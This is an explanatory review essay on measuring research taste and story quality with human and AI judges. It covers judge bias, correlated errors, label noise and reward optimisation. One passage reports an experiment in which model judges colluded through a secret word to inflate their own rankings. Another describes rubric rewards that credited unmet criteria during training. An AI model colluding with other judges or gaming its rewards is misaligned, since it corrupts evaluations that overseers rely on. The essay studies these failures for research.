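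But the model also learns whatever habits editors share, such as a preference for fashionable theories, surprising findings or a certain style of argument. A panel that ignored fashion and judged only the quality of the ideas would then predict editors' decisions less accurately than the model. Accurate predictions therefore don't show whether the model has learned to recognize merit or only what editors like. A better test would be whether other researchers get the same results when they repeat the work that the model rates highly, or whether a model trained on one field's journals can judge work in a field with different fashions.

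### Citations and later papers

Citations come from a whole field instead of a few reviewers. *TastyBench* (2025) uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, and tests whether models can rank papers by it from a summary of their ideas. The frontier models of the time did this badly. *TastyBench* concludes that they did not have superhuman research taste, but no human took the test, so the results don't show whether the models were worse than people.

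The report itself suggests that citation velocity may be a flawed measure. A tool that many people can use straight away gains citations faster than a deeper result that takes years to absorb. Famous authors and popular topics also attract citations, and a summary of the idea doesn't show who wrote the paper. A model could therefore judge the ideas correctly and still get the ranking wrong. SciTaste-Bench uses a bibliometric index, a figure calculated from publication records. Such an index can adjust for a paper's age and field, but it can't show whether people cited the paper for its merit.

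*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu et al., 2026) tests how closely models' research proposals match what researchers did next. Six models received a snapshot of the literature ending in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four research areas. The study compared these proposals with the papers that the same research communities published in 2026. The models often chose similar broad directions, but the specific approaches they proposed matched far less closely.

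This method needs no panel of judges, and the answers can't leak into the training data of a model finished before the papers appeared. But it treats the research community's choices as correct, so it would give a low score to a proposal for an excellent experiment that nobody thought of and a high score to one for a mediocre study that fifty groups published. This is a serious limitation for safety research, because one reason to want AI systems to do that research is that people may be neglecting important questions.

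### Running the experiments

The most direct way to find out whether an idea works is to try it. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers and asked human experts and language models to predict which had performed better in experiments. On ideas from natural language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than guessing. A model that the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier results and given a tool for finding papers was right 64.4% of the time. Because the experiments show which method scored higher, differences in taste can't explain the experts' errors.

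Trying an idea can also change how good people think it is. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas from either experts or a language model, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After seeing the finished projects, reviewers lowered their scores significantly more for the model's ideas than for the experts', which closed the gap. Judgments of the proposals alone had been biased in the model's favour, and having more reviewers read them would not have revealed the bias.

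Two more recent benchmarks, rTaste and TasteVal, also rely on running experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a model uses experiments to make progress on a given problem. The model designs an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent so that programming skill doesn't affect the comparison. If a model reaches an expert's score with half the computing power, it counts as having twice the expert's taste.

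Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. The baseline needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about 30 times as much per run. Opus 5.5 is newer than the models in the original TASTE study, but the difference between the tests probably matters more. In TasteVal, the next experiment reveals a model's bad guess, while in TASTE the model has to judge from the description alone.

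Even when experiments are executed, the choice of score can change forecasts of how quickly AI will speed up research. Measured by efficiency, the best models' taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. When the same runs are scored by the final results the models reached, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

TasteVal also gives every model its research problem, so it doesn't test the ability to pick interesting problems, which Sherburn counts as part of research taste. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, looking at both the choice of questions and the design of studies in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. In AI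 safety, an experiment can show that a technique reduces deception on a benchmark, but people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the kind of deception that matters, and no quick experiment can settle that.

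## Can AI models replace the human judges?

Training a model to write stories takes more judgments than people could supply. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) compares eight stories per prompt on up to 13 criteria, which requires up to 364 comparisons. Models have to do nearly all of this judging, so a developer needs to know how their errors differ from people's and how many human judgments it takes to limit those errors.

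### How a model judge works

To have a model judge compare two lighthouse stories, a developer might proceed like this:

1. Write a prompt containing the original request, a rubric and the two stories, labelled A and B.
2. Have the judge comment on each story before it decides.
3. Have it end with "A", "B" or "tie", so that a program can read the verdict.
4. Swap the stories and ask again. If the judge picks whichever story comes first both times, record a tie.

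The developer can also ask the judge to score a single story. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of AI judges, notes drawbacks of both pairwise comparisons and single scores. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items, while single scores may miss small differences and are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

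The same prompt can produce different verdicts because a language model picks its words partly at random. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at a common randomness setting.

A trained reward model usually also starts as a language model, but training on people's choices has changed its weights. The standard kind gives the same story the same score every time, without reasons. A developer can change what a model judge rewards by editing the prompt, but generally needs new comparisons to change what a reward model rewards.

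In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) found that prompting alone wasn't good enough for judging video clips with sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 80% of 200 easy pairs, in which one clip came from a clearly better generator. It agreed on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, in which the same generator had made both clips from the same prompt. They therefore had people label 9,146 hard pairs and trained a reward model that writes out its reasons before choosing a clip.

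### Asking the same judge again

Suppose a judge rates stories from 1 to 10 and likes elaborate prose more than human readers do. Over endless repeats, it would rate one elaborate story 0.8 points too high on average. Its individual ratings also scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 0.7. The typical total error is the square root of the squared random error plus the squared bias:

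| Ratings averaged | Random error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 7 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Endlessly many | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Asking seven times costs seven times as much and reduces total error by about a fifth. More repeats could barely reduce it further.

When a judge chooses between two stories, taking the majority of repeated verdicts can make errors more common, because it strengthens whichever preference the judge already has. If the judge picks the wrong story in a pair 60% of the time, the majority of seven verdicts will be wrong 71% of the time. One benchmark that Motwani and colleagues used has its judge compare each pair seven times, which gives 280 verdicts but on only 40 pairs of stories.

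### Panels of judges with shared errors

A panel of different models should do better, since one model's bias might cancel another's. How much better depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each of k judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then:

variance of the panel's average error = σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

With independent errors (ρ = 0), this is σ²/k, the familiar result for averaging. With identical errors (ρ = 1), it is σ², so the extra judges add nothing. In between, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many judges join. Dividing σ² by the panel's variance gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

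effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ, the average correlation between two models' errors, for nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

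The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of the overlap in the models' errors could arise because ambiguous items are hard for every judge. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed on the answer, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8, so people share errors too, though less than models do. The items were mostly questions about logic and plausibility, and correlations between judges might be higher or lower for taste in fiction.

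Using models from different companies may not make a panel's errors much more independent. In Kohli's main test, models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than models from different families (0.44 and 0.39). The difference was larger in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling (0.53 and 0.34). The study's 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but the panel still outperformed every member. A panel can therefore be a sensible choice, especially since a developer can't identify its best member without human labels.

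### Position, length and familiar style

Position bias is easy to measure by showing a judge the same two responses in both orders. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) did this with five small models. Claude 3 Haiku chose whichever response came second for 40% of pairs, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose whichever came first for 42%. Having the models comment on each response before comparing the two lowered these rates to 26% and 24%. Newer and larger judges may do better, but all nine of Kohli's judges still favoured the first response on a preference task, despite an instruction not to.

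Length is harder to deal with because longer answers are sometimes better. On one set of machine-written summaries, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* found that length correlated strongly with people's quality scores (0.79). Correcting the judge for length made it worse at finding the best summaries. The correction helped only on a dataset where the human labels didn't share the judge's preference. A developer can't tell from the judge alone whether the human labels share its preference.

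AI judges also tend to favour familiar text. *Play Favorites* (2025) describes earlier findings that models score their own outputs higher, and do the same for text with low perplexity, meaning its next words are easy to predict. These could be partly the same bias, since a model's own writing is predictable to it. Either would be a problem for fiction, because a judge might reward the most typical AI prose. This may be why one judge in Tutone and colleagues' study gave every AI story full marks for creativity.

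*BiasScope* (2026) points out that most studies test for biases that researchers already suspect. It proposes an automated search for unknown ones, though people still have to decide which of the preferences the search finds count as biases.

### How closely models match people across tasks

The broadest check is JUDGE-BENCH, which has 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had judged. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the same items, usually with the instructions that the people had received. The models are long out of date, so the variation between tasks is more informative than the scores.

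GPT-4o was the best overall, with an average correlation of 0.50 on tasks that used a scale and an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks that used categories. Its results for individual datasets varied enormously:

| Task | GPT-4o's agreement with people | A single person's agreement with the group |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of recipes (correlation) | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Quality of news summaries (correlation) | 0.59 | 0.62 |
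| Chat about a given topic, scale (correlation) | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (kappa) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

GPT-4o matched the group's view on recipes better than a single person typically did, but on safety it agreed with people less than chance would predict. Models often refused to answer safety questions, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing answers with random ones. Random answers would pull kappa towards zero, so they can't explain a clearly negative score.

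On the tasks rated on a scale, all 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues cautiously suggest that models and non-experts may both rely on surface features. The models also agreed with people more about human-written text than about machine-written text, which could mean that they favour machine writing. But the two kinds of text came from different datasets, so differences between the tasks could also explain the gap.

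### Testing a judge without an answer key

A correlation of 0.59 means little until we know how well a person would do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with each human rater in turn. The test needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items:

1. Set aside one rater, Ana.
2. For each item, calculate how closely Ana's rating matches those of the remaining raters, and how closely the model's rating does.
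3. Count how often the model does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than Ana's, after deducting a small allowance from Ana's share because human ratings cost more.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt.

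The test requires the same people to rate all the items, which rarely happens in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items with three human ratings each, swaps one of the three for the model's rating, and measures how much disagreement changes. The model passes if the swap increases disagreement by no more than 10%, allowing for chance. About 100 items are often enough. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each model used whichever prompt suited it best.

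Passing the test shows that the model is about as good as one typical rater, but not that it can replace a whole panel, because three ratings from one model share the same quirks. A model can also pass by sharing the raters' biases, such as a preference for long stories. Omar and colleagues add that a model can pass while disagreeing with a minority of raters, and suggest running the test separately for each group.

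Forcing raters to pick one answer can also distort the comparison when more than one answer is reasonable. Suppose people and a model both think that a comment could fairly count as either toxic or harmless. If people tend to answer "toxic" and the model tends to answer "harmless", they will seem to disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In its study of toxicity ratings, the judge chosen from five by the usual method performed 34% worse than the judge chosen by the paper's method.

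### Correcting a judge with a few human ratings

A developer can use a biased judge if they can measure the bias. In prediction-powered inference, the judge rates every output, and people rate a small random sample of them:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + average of (human rating − judge's rating) on the sample

Suppose an AI judge rates 10,000 stories and its average rating is 7.4. Human readers rate 200 of those stories and average 6.1, while the AI averages 7.3 on the same 200. The AI's ratings are 1.2 points too high on average, so we subtract 1.2 from 7.4 and estimate that readers would give all the stories an average of 6.2.

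This method is more precise than using the 200 human ratings alone if the differences between the readers' and the judge's ratings vary less than the readers' ratings do. If the readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the differences have one of 1.2, the method is about as precise as using 310 human ratings alone, because 200 × (1.5 / 1.2)² = 312.5. With a poor judge, the differences could vary more than the readers' ratings, and this simple version would be less precise than using the human ratings alone.

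The same idea works for pass-or-fail verdicts. Suppose a judge passes 70% of stories, and a human-labelled sample shows that it passes 90% of good stories and 40% of bad ones. If x is the share of good stories, then 0.9x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.7, so x is 60%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) compares this kind of correction with using human labels alone. Its advantage is greatest when the judge is accurate and about half the outputs are good. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also allows the judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output, which matters if, for example, the judge is harsher on poems than on stories.

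Kohli describes a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. In the story example, 200 human ratings combined with the judge's could then replace at most 400 human ratings alone. The proof covers tasks with ground truth, so applying it to stories means treating readers' verdicts as the truth. The limit is most restrictive for the newest models, because there may be no judge more capable than they are.

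These methods correct an average, which is enough to compare two writing systems. They don't show which of the 10,000 stories the judge overrated, so they can't correct the individual scores that training uses.

### Models that judge one another

EigenBench (ICLR 2026) uses no human labels. It measures how well models live up to a "constitution", a list of criteria for a trait such as kindness. Two models answer the same question, often one from Reddit, and a third, which isn't told which model wrote which answer, picks the one that better fits the criteria. The method then fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model to many such choices, allowing for judges that interpret the criteria differently. This produces a table of the trust score each judge gives each model.

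A model's final score is the average trust it receives, weighted by the scores of the judges. Suppose model A gives 70% of its trust to its own answers and 30% to B's, while B gives 60% to A's and 40% to its own. If A's score is a and B's is 1 − a, then:

a = 0.7 × a + 0.6 × (1 − a)

This gives A a score of 2/3 and B a score of 1/3. A simple average of the judges' scores would have given A 0.65, so the weighting makes little difference here, but it matters more when the judges disagree strongly. Chang and colleagues justify the weighting by assuming that a model that behaves more kindly is also a better judge of kindness. They concede that this may not hold for every trait, since a plainspoken model may be no better at judging plain speech.

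To check the method, Chang and colleagues had seven people, including some of the researchers, make the same kind of choices about kindness. The average distance between two judges' trust scores was 0.313, both for two people and for a person and a model. But the average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those zeros it is 0.366, so people's scores were, on average, closer to the models' scores than to one another's.

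Each person judged only about 50 questions, so random error probably inflated the distances between people and made the models look even better by comparison. The check also compared people with individual models rather than with the weighted consensus, and seven people are too few to represent human views of kindness.

The other check used GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The consensus ranking was close to the ranking by accuracy, with a Kendall's tau of 0.77. It put the four weakest models in the right order, but it ordered only 19 of the 28 pairs correctly among the eight strongest, whose accuracy ranged from 62% to 84%. The third most accurate model came eighth.

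Consensus probably works on GPQA because models that know the answer agree, while models that don't know it often make different mistakes. If most models make the same mistake, the consensus will be wrong, and weighting by trust may give the mistaken models more influence. Models that all prefer elaborate prose would agree as confidently as models that can all recognise good prose, so the GPQA result doesn't show that the method would rank writers correctly.

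Judges could also collude. Chang and colleagues instructed copies of one model to put a secret word in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. The copies' scores rose rapidly as more of them joined. The copies didn't always follow the instruction, and Chang and colleagues expect that a more forceful instruction would let them dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

### Rubric scores as rewards

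In reinforcement learning with a rubric, the judge's verdicts on the criteria determine the reward. Suppose a rubric gives three points for a clear plot, two for fresh imagery and one for a consistent narrator. A story with a clear plot and a consistent narrator but stale imagery gets 4 out of 6, or 0.67. In a common training method, the model writes several stories for the same prompt, and the algorithm subtracts their average reward from each story's reward. If the average is 0.50, this story is 0.17 above it, and training makes the model more likely to write similar stories.

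Motwani and colleagues changed two parts of this procedure to train Qwen3-4B, a small model. A frozen copy of the model compared the stories in pairs on each criterion, and a story's reward was its share of wins. The researchers also introduced the criteria gradually, adding one every 100 training steps and giving the newest half the total weight. With a fixed rubric, the reward had kept rising while the stories showed no consistent improvement.

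GPT-5.2 then compared the trained models' stories with those of the original model:

| Type of reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Most of the gain came from using comparisons. Adding criteria gradually seems to help a little more, but how much is uncertain. When Motwani and colleagues tried three random orders for the criteria, the win rate ranged from 73.9% to 81.0%. That 7.1-point range is wider than the 4.3-point gap between 69.6% and 73.9%.

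People also preferred the new stories. Three professional annotators compared 500 pairs each and chose the trained model's story over the original model's 70.5% of the time. This shows that a model can improve its writing using only its own verdicts and a rubric that people wrote. But the model started from a low level, and even after training it lost 72% of its comparisons with a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family, with GPT-5.2 as the judge. The annotators also didn't compare it with the model trained on a fixed rubric, so the evidence that the new method beats the old one comes only from model judges.

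Different judges can give quite different rewards for the same work. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had six models check whether cited sources were relevant to a claim and supported it. The models disagreed on 378 of 1,248 decisions (30%). Many disagreements about relevance concerned sources that were on the right topic but contradicted the claim. The rubric was unclear about how to treat these sources, so clearer wording might have helped more than a better judge.

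Leung and colleagues also compared eight AI judges with labels that a person had reviewed. GPT-5-mini was the best at judging relevance and cost less than a twentieth as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Judges with similar overall accuracy made different kinds of mistakes, some accepting too many bad citations and others rejecting too many good ones.

The effect of these errors on training depends on their pattern. If a judge adds the same amount to every story's score, subtracting the average score removes the error. If a pass-or-fail judge is so lenient that every story for a prompt passes, the stories all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, while a preference for some feature, such as length, pushes the model toward that feature at every step.

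The stories compared during training also come from the same model and the same prompt, like the hard pairs on which Gemini agreed with people only 60% of the time. A developer who tests a judge on stories from very different models may therefore overestimate how well it will work in training. A better test would use pairs of stories from the model being trained, with new human verdicts collected as the model's writing changes.

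## How much improvement does an imprecise measure allow?

The simplest way to get better writing from a score is to have a model write several stories for the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Training with rewards is more complicated, but it also works by favouring outputs that score well. A short calculation shows how much errors in the score reduce the improvement from the simpler method.

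### Keeping the best of sixteen stories

Suppose a model writes n stories whose true quality has a standard deviation of σ, and their scores have a correlation of ρ with that quality. If quality and score jointly follow a normal distribution, a story whose score is z standard deviations above average is, on average, ρ × σ × z better than an average story. The highest of n scores lies, on average, e(n) standard deviations above the mean, where e(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Therefore:

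expected gain = ρ × σ × e(n)

The gain is the improvement over picking a story at random. For 16 stories, e(n) is 1.77.

If the score's errors are independent of quality, ρ is the square root of the score's reliability. The covariance between score and quality is then σ², the variance of quality. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives ρ as σ divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and the square of that ratio is the reliability.

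| How each story gets its score | Reliability | Correlation with quality | Gain from 16 stories, in standard deviations of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Average of four ratings | 0.57 | 0.76 | 1.33 |
| Perfect measure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.77 |

Three-quarters of the variation in single ratings is noise, yet they deliver half the gain of a perfect measure. A developer could also make up for noisy ratings by generating more stories, but e(n) grows very slowly. With one rating per story, it would take nearly 3,000 stories to match a perfect measure applied to 16. If the developer can afford 64 ratings in total, the best plan lies between many stories and many ratings:

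| Stories | Ratings per story | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 32 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.94 |

The winning story's score exaggerates how good it is. On average, the fraction of its lead that reflects real quality equals the reliability of the scores, so with one rating per story, three-quarters of the lead is luck.

The gain also shrinks when the stories are more alike in quality. In the earlier example of readers' ratings, the true scores had a standard deviation of 0.69 points and a single rating had an error of 1.2 points, so keeping the highest-rated of 16 stories gained 0.61 points. If the true scores' standard deviation were half as large, the reliability of one rating would fall from 0.25 to 0.08, and the gain would fall to 0.17 points.

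Bias also lowers ρ, but averaging more ratings doesn't remove it. Suppose readers like long stories so much that their true scores correlate at only 0.6 with the quality the developer wants. Even with unlimited readers, the gain from choosing the highest-rated of 16 stories would be 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06 standard deviations. Four ratings from unbiased readers would give a larger gain. In this model, bias only makes the gain smaller, but with real measures, strong optimisation can lower quality.

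### Can training average out the noise?

Developers usually train a reward model on many labels rather than select by one reader's rating. The model can be more precise than any single label because random errors in the labels have no pattern for it to learn. In simulations by Richie and colleagues, a model trained on very noisy labels agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other. If a reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with quality, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 stories would gain 1.41 standard deviations in quality, more than selecting by the average of four ratings.

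*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges to compare up to 300,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Much smaller models learned from its choices, then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. When random errors reversed 33.6% of the large model's choices, the quality of the picked responses, as scored by the large model, still rose with the number of choices the smaller models learned from. The increase followed the same kind of curve as without the errors, though the curve fitted slightly less well.

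The benefit of adding labels shrinks quickly. The best gain rose roughly with √log M, where M is the number of labels, though plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest model. Increasing the number of labels from 600 to 300,000 raised the best gain, and raising it by half that amount again would take roughly 7 million labels if the gain follows log M, or 15 million if it follows √log M.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the gain, for a simplified case in which the quality of responses follows a normal distribution:

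gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

K measures how far optimisation has moved the model, as the KL divergence between its old and new output distributions. The number p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Keeping the best of 16 outputs gives a K of 1.84, so the limit is 1.92σ, slightly above the 1.77σ that a perfect measure achieves. With few labels, the second term is smaller, and optimising harder cannot raise the limit. A developer should therefore increase K only about as fast as the logarithm of the number of labels.

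This is good evidence that a reward model can average out random errors. We can infer little from it about human labels, because the large model both supplied the labels and set the standard of quality, so the labels could not share a bias. Reward models also don't always average out errors well. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that they tend to memorise wrong patterns in noisy data.

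### The price of noisy labels

Even when averaging works, the developer has to pay for the extra labels. Suppose a reward model has to learn that stories with fresh imagery are better than stories without it in 55% of pairs. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the errors multiply the lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε, as judges' errors shrank the measured gap between two writing systems in the earlier example. If ε is 0.2, the stories with fresh imagery are labeled better in only 53% of pairs.

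The scatter in the observed win rate barely changes. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to detect a lead that is 1 − 2ε times as large.

Nobody can observe ε directly for a subjective quality, but the earlier formula linking accuracy to the agreement rate a, with p = 1 − ε, gives (1 − 2ε)² = 2a − 1. Therefore:

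labels needed ∝ 1 / (2a − 1)

| Agreement rate | Accuracy of one label | Labels needed to replace one error-free label |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 16.7 |
| 60% | 72% | 5.0 |
| 68% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 80% | 89% | 1.7 |

Raising agreement from 53% to 68% is therefore worth about six times as many labels (0.36 / 0.06).

Mathematical guarantees for preference training contain the same factor. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It corrects DPO for a known rate ε of wrong labels and proves that the trained model's shortfall from the best possible reward is at most of order 1/(1 − 2ε) × √(m/N), where m is the number of parameters and N the number of labels. Keeping this bound constant again requires N to grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². *How Well Can Preference Optimization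 Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) gives the same rate apart from a logarithmic factor. Both are worst-case guarantees under simplifying assumptions, so actual training may need fewer labels.

In the TASTE study of research proposals, Baig and colleagues had researchers discuss their disagreements, then kept only the judgments held with strong confidence. Agreement rose from 53% to 68%, but those judgments made up only about 18% of the comparisons after discussion. If each was worth six of the original labels, together they were worth about 1.1 times the original set. Discussion also took time, so for training a model, it might have been better to have the researchers judge more proposals instead. This reasoning doesn't apply to a benchmark, because each of its answers has to be right.

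The factor of six is also uncertain, because it changes a lot when agreement rates near 50% change slightly. If the true rates were 57% and 60%, the better labels would be worth only 1.4 times as much.

The formula also assumes that judges are equally likely to err on every pair. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement. Suppose judges always agree on half the pairs and agree 53% of the time on the other, more difficult half. Their overall agreement is 76.5%, so by the formula, the developer needs 1.9 times as many labels as with perfect judges. For the difficult pairs alone, the developer needs nearly 17 times as many. A reward model could learn the obvious differences from such data and still be nearly useless for choosing between two competent stories.

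### What more labels cannot fix

More labels don't help if judges can't tell good outputs from bad ones at all. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail judge whose mistakes are random. They describe the judge by one number:

J = share of good outputs that pass − share of bad outputs that pass

A judge that passes 90% of good stories and 40% of bad ones has a J of 0.5. In a mathematical model by Rad and colleagues, training eventually reaches the same result for any J above zero, but a lower J makes it slower. Training has no effect when J is zero, and it makes the trained model worse when J is below zero. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards, its accuracy rose, stayed the same or fell as the mathematical model predicts.

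In practice, random errors can also lower the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, but also reduce final accuracy when training time is fixed or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In one study, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30%.

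Collecting more labels does not fix a wrong specification. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models learned from rubrics. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge, yet judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge applied the rubric well, but the rubric left out much of what made an answer good.

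Pairwise labels also don't directly show how much better one output is than another. Suppose one writing style produces a slightly better story than another style for nine prompts out of ten, but an unreadable one for the tenth. It wins 90% of comparisons, but a developer might reasonably prefer the other style, which never fails. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that any algorithm that learns from preferences alone will, in some situations, produce a model that is far from the best one available.

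Noise in judges' comparisons can partly solve this problem. If judges make fewer mistakes when the difference is large, a developer can estimate its size from how consistently they choose the same option. The Bradley-Terry model relies on this. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* objects that consistency may not reliably indicate how strong a preference is, and that preferences can be insufficient even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. To protect against rare disasters, a developer probably also needs ratings on a fixed scale.

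### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) proposes a method called PACE (Proxy Alignment and Curvature Expansion), which forecasts how much a proxy score can improve outputs before a developer pays for the training. It requires a set of items, each with a proxy score and at least two human ratings.

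PACE models gentle optimisation by giving each item a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score, so high-scoring items become somewhat more common. The strength of the optimisation, d, is the KL divergence between the new weights and equal weights. The forecast for the rise in the average human rating is:

gain = A√d + Bd

A measures how well the proxy agrees with people. It equals √2 times the correlation between the proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. A√d therefore has the same form as the best-of-n result, which multiplies the correlation by the standard deviation and by a measure of how strongly the developer selects.

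B measures how the curve bends. If Z is the proxy score, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and H is the human rating minus its average, then:

B = average of (H × Z²) − ⅔ × average of (H × Z) × average of Z³

The first part compares items with extreme proxy scores to items with middling ones, and the second corrects for a lopsided distribution of proxy scores. When B is negative, improvement starts to level off as d grows. For example, with A = 0.6 and B = −0.4, the forecast improvement is 0.085 at d = 0.025 and 0.150 at d = 0.10. Without B, quadrupling d would double the improvement.

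Choi and colleagues tested the forecast on human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. One rater's scores served as the proxy, and the average of the other raters was the target. In a fourth test, GPT-4o's scores were the proxy for people's ratings of the summaries. Each time, the researchers calculated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the other 70%, repeating this with 50 random splits. These were the average errors at d = 0.10:

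| Items and proxy | Actual gain | Error of PACE | Error using A alone | Error using reliability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human rater | 0.215 | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Summaries, GPT-4o | 0.068 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.151 |
| Translations, human rater | 0.852 | 0.085 | 0.130 | 0.623 |
| Stories, human rater | 0.333 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.021 |

Taking the square root of reliability in the best-of-n formula assumes that the score equals true quality plus unrelated error. The reliability forecast makes the same assumption and uses no evidence of whether the proxy's scores agree with people's, so its errors show what can go wrong with that step. With GPT-4o as the proxy, the forecast's error was more than twice the actual gain. When Choi and colleagues replaced the proxy with random or shuffled scores, the actual gain fell to about zero, but the forecast still predicted a large one.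 On the stories, the assumption did little harm.

Other ways of fitting a curve to the same ratings did about as well as PACE, and on the stories the improvement from including B was too small to distinguish from chance. The test items came from the same prompts and systems as the calibration items, so the forecasts might be less accurate for new prompts or systems.

The main limitation is that Choi and colleagues tested the forecast mostly for d up to 0.10, while even keeping the better of two outputs usually has a d of about 0.19. A developer can use PACE to predict whether gentle optimisation would help, but not to forecast the result of keeping the best of 16 outputs.

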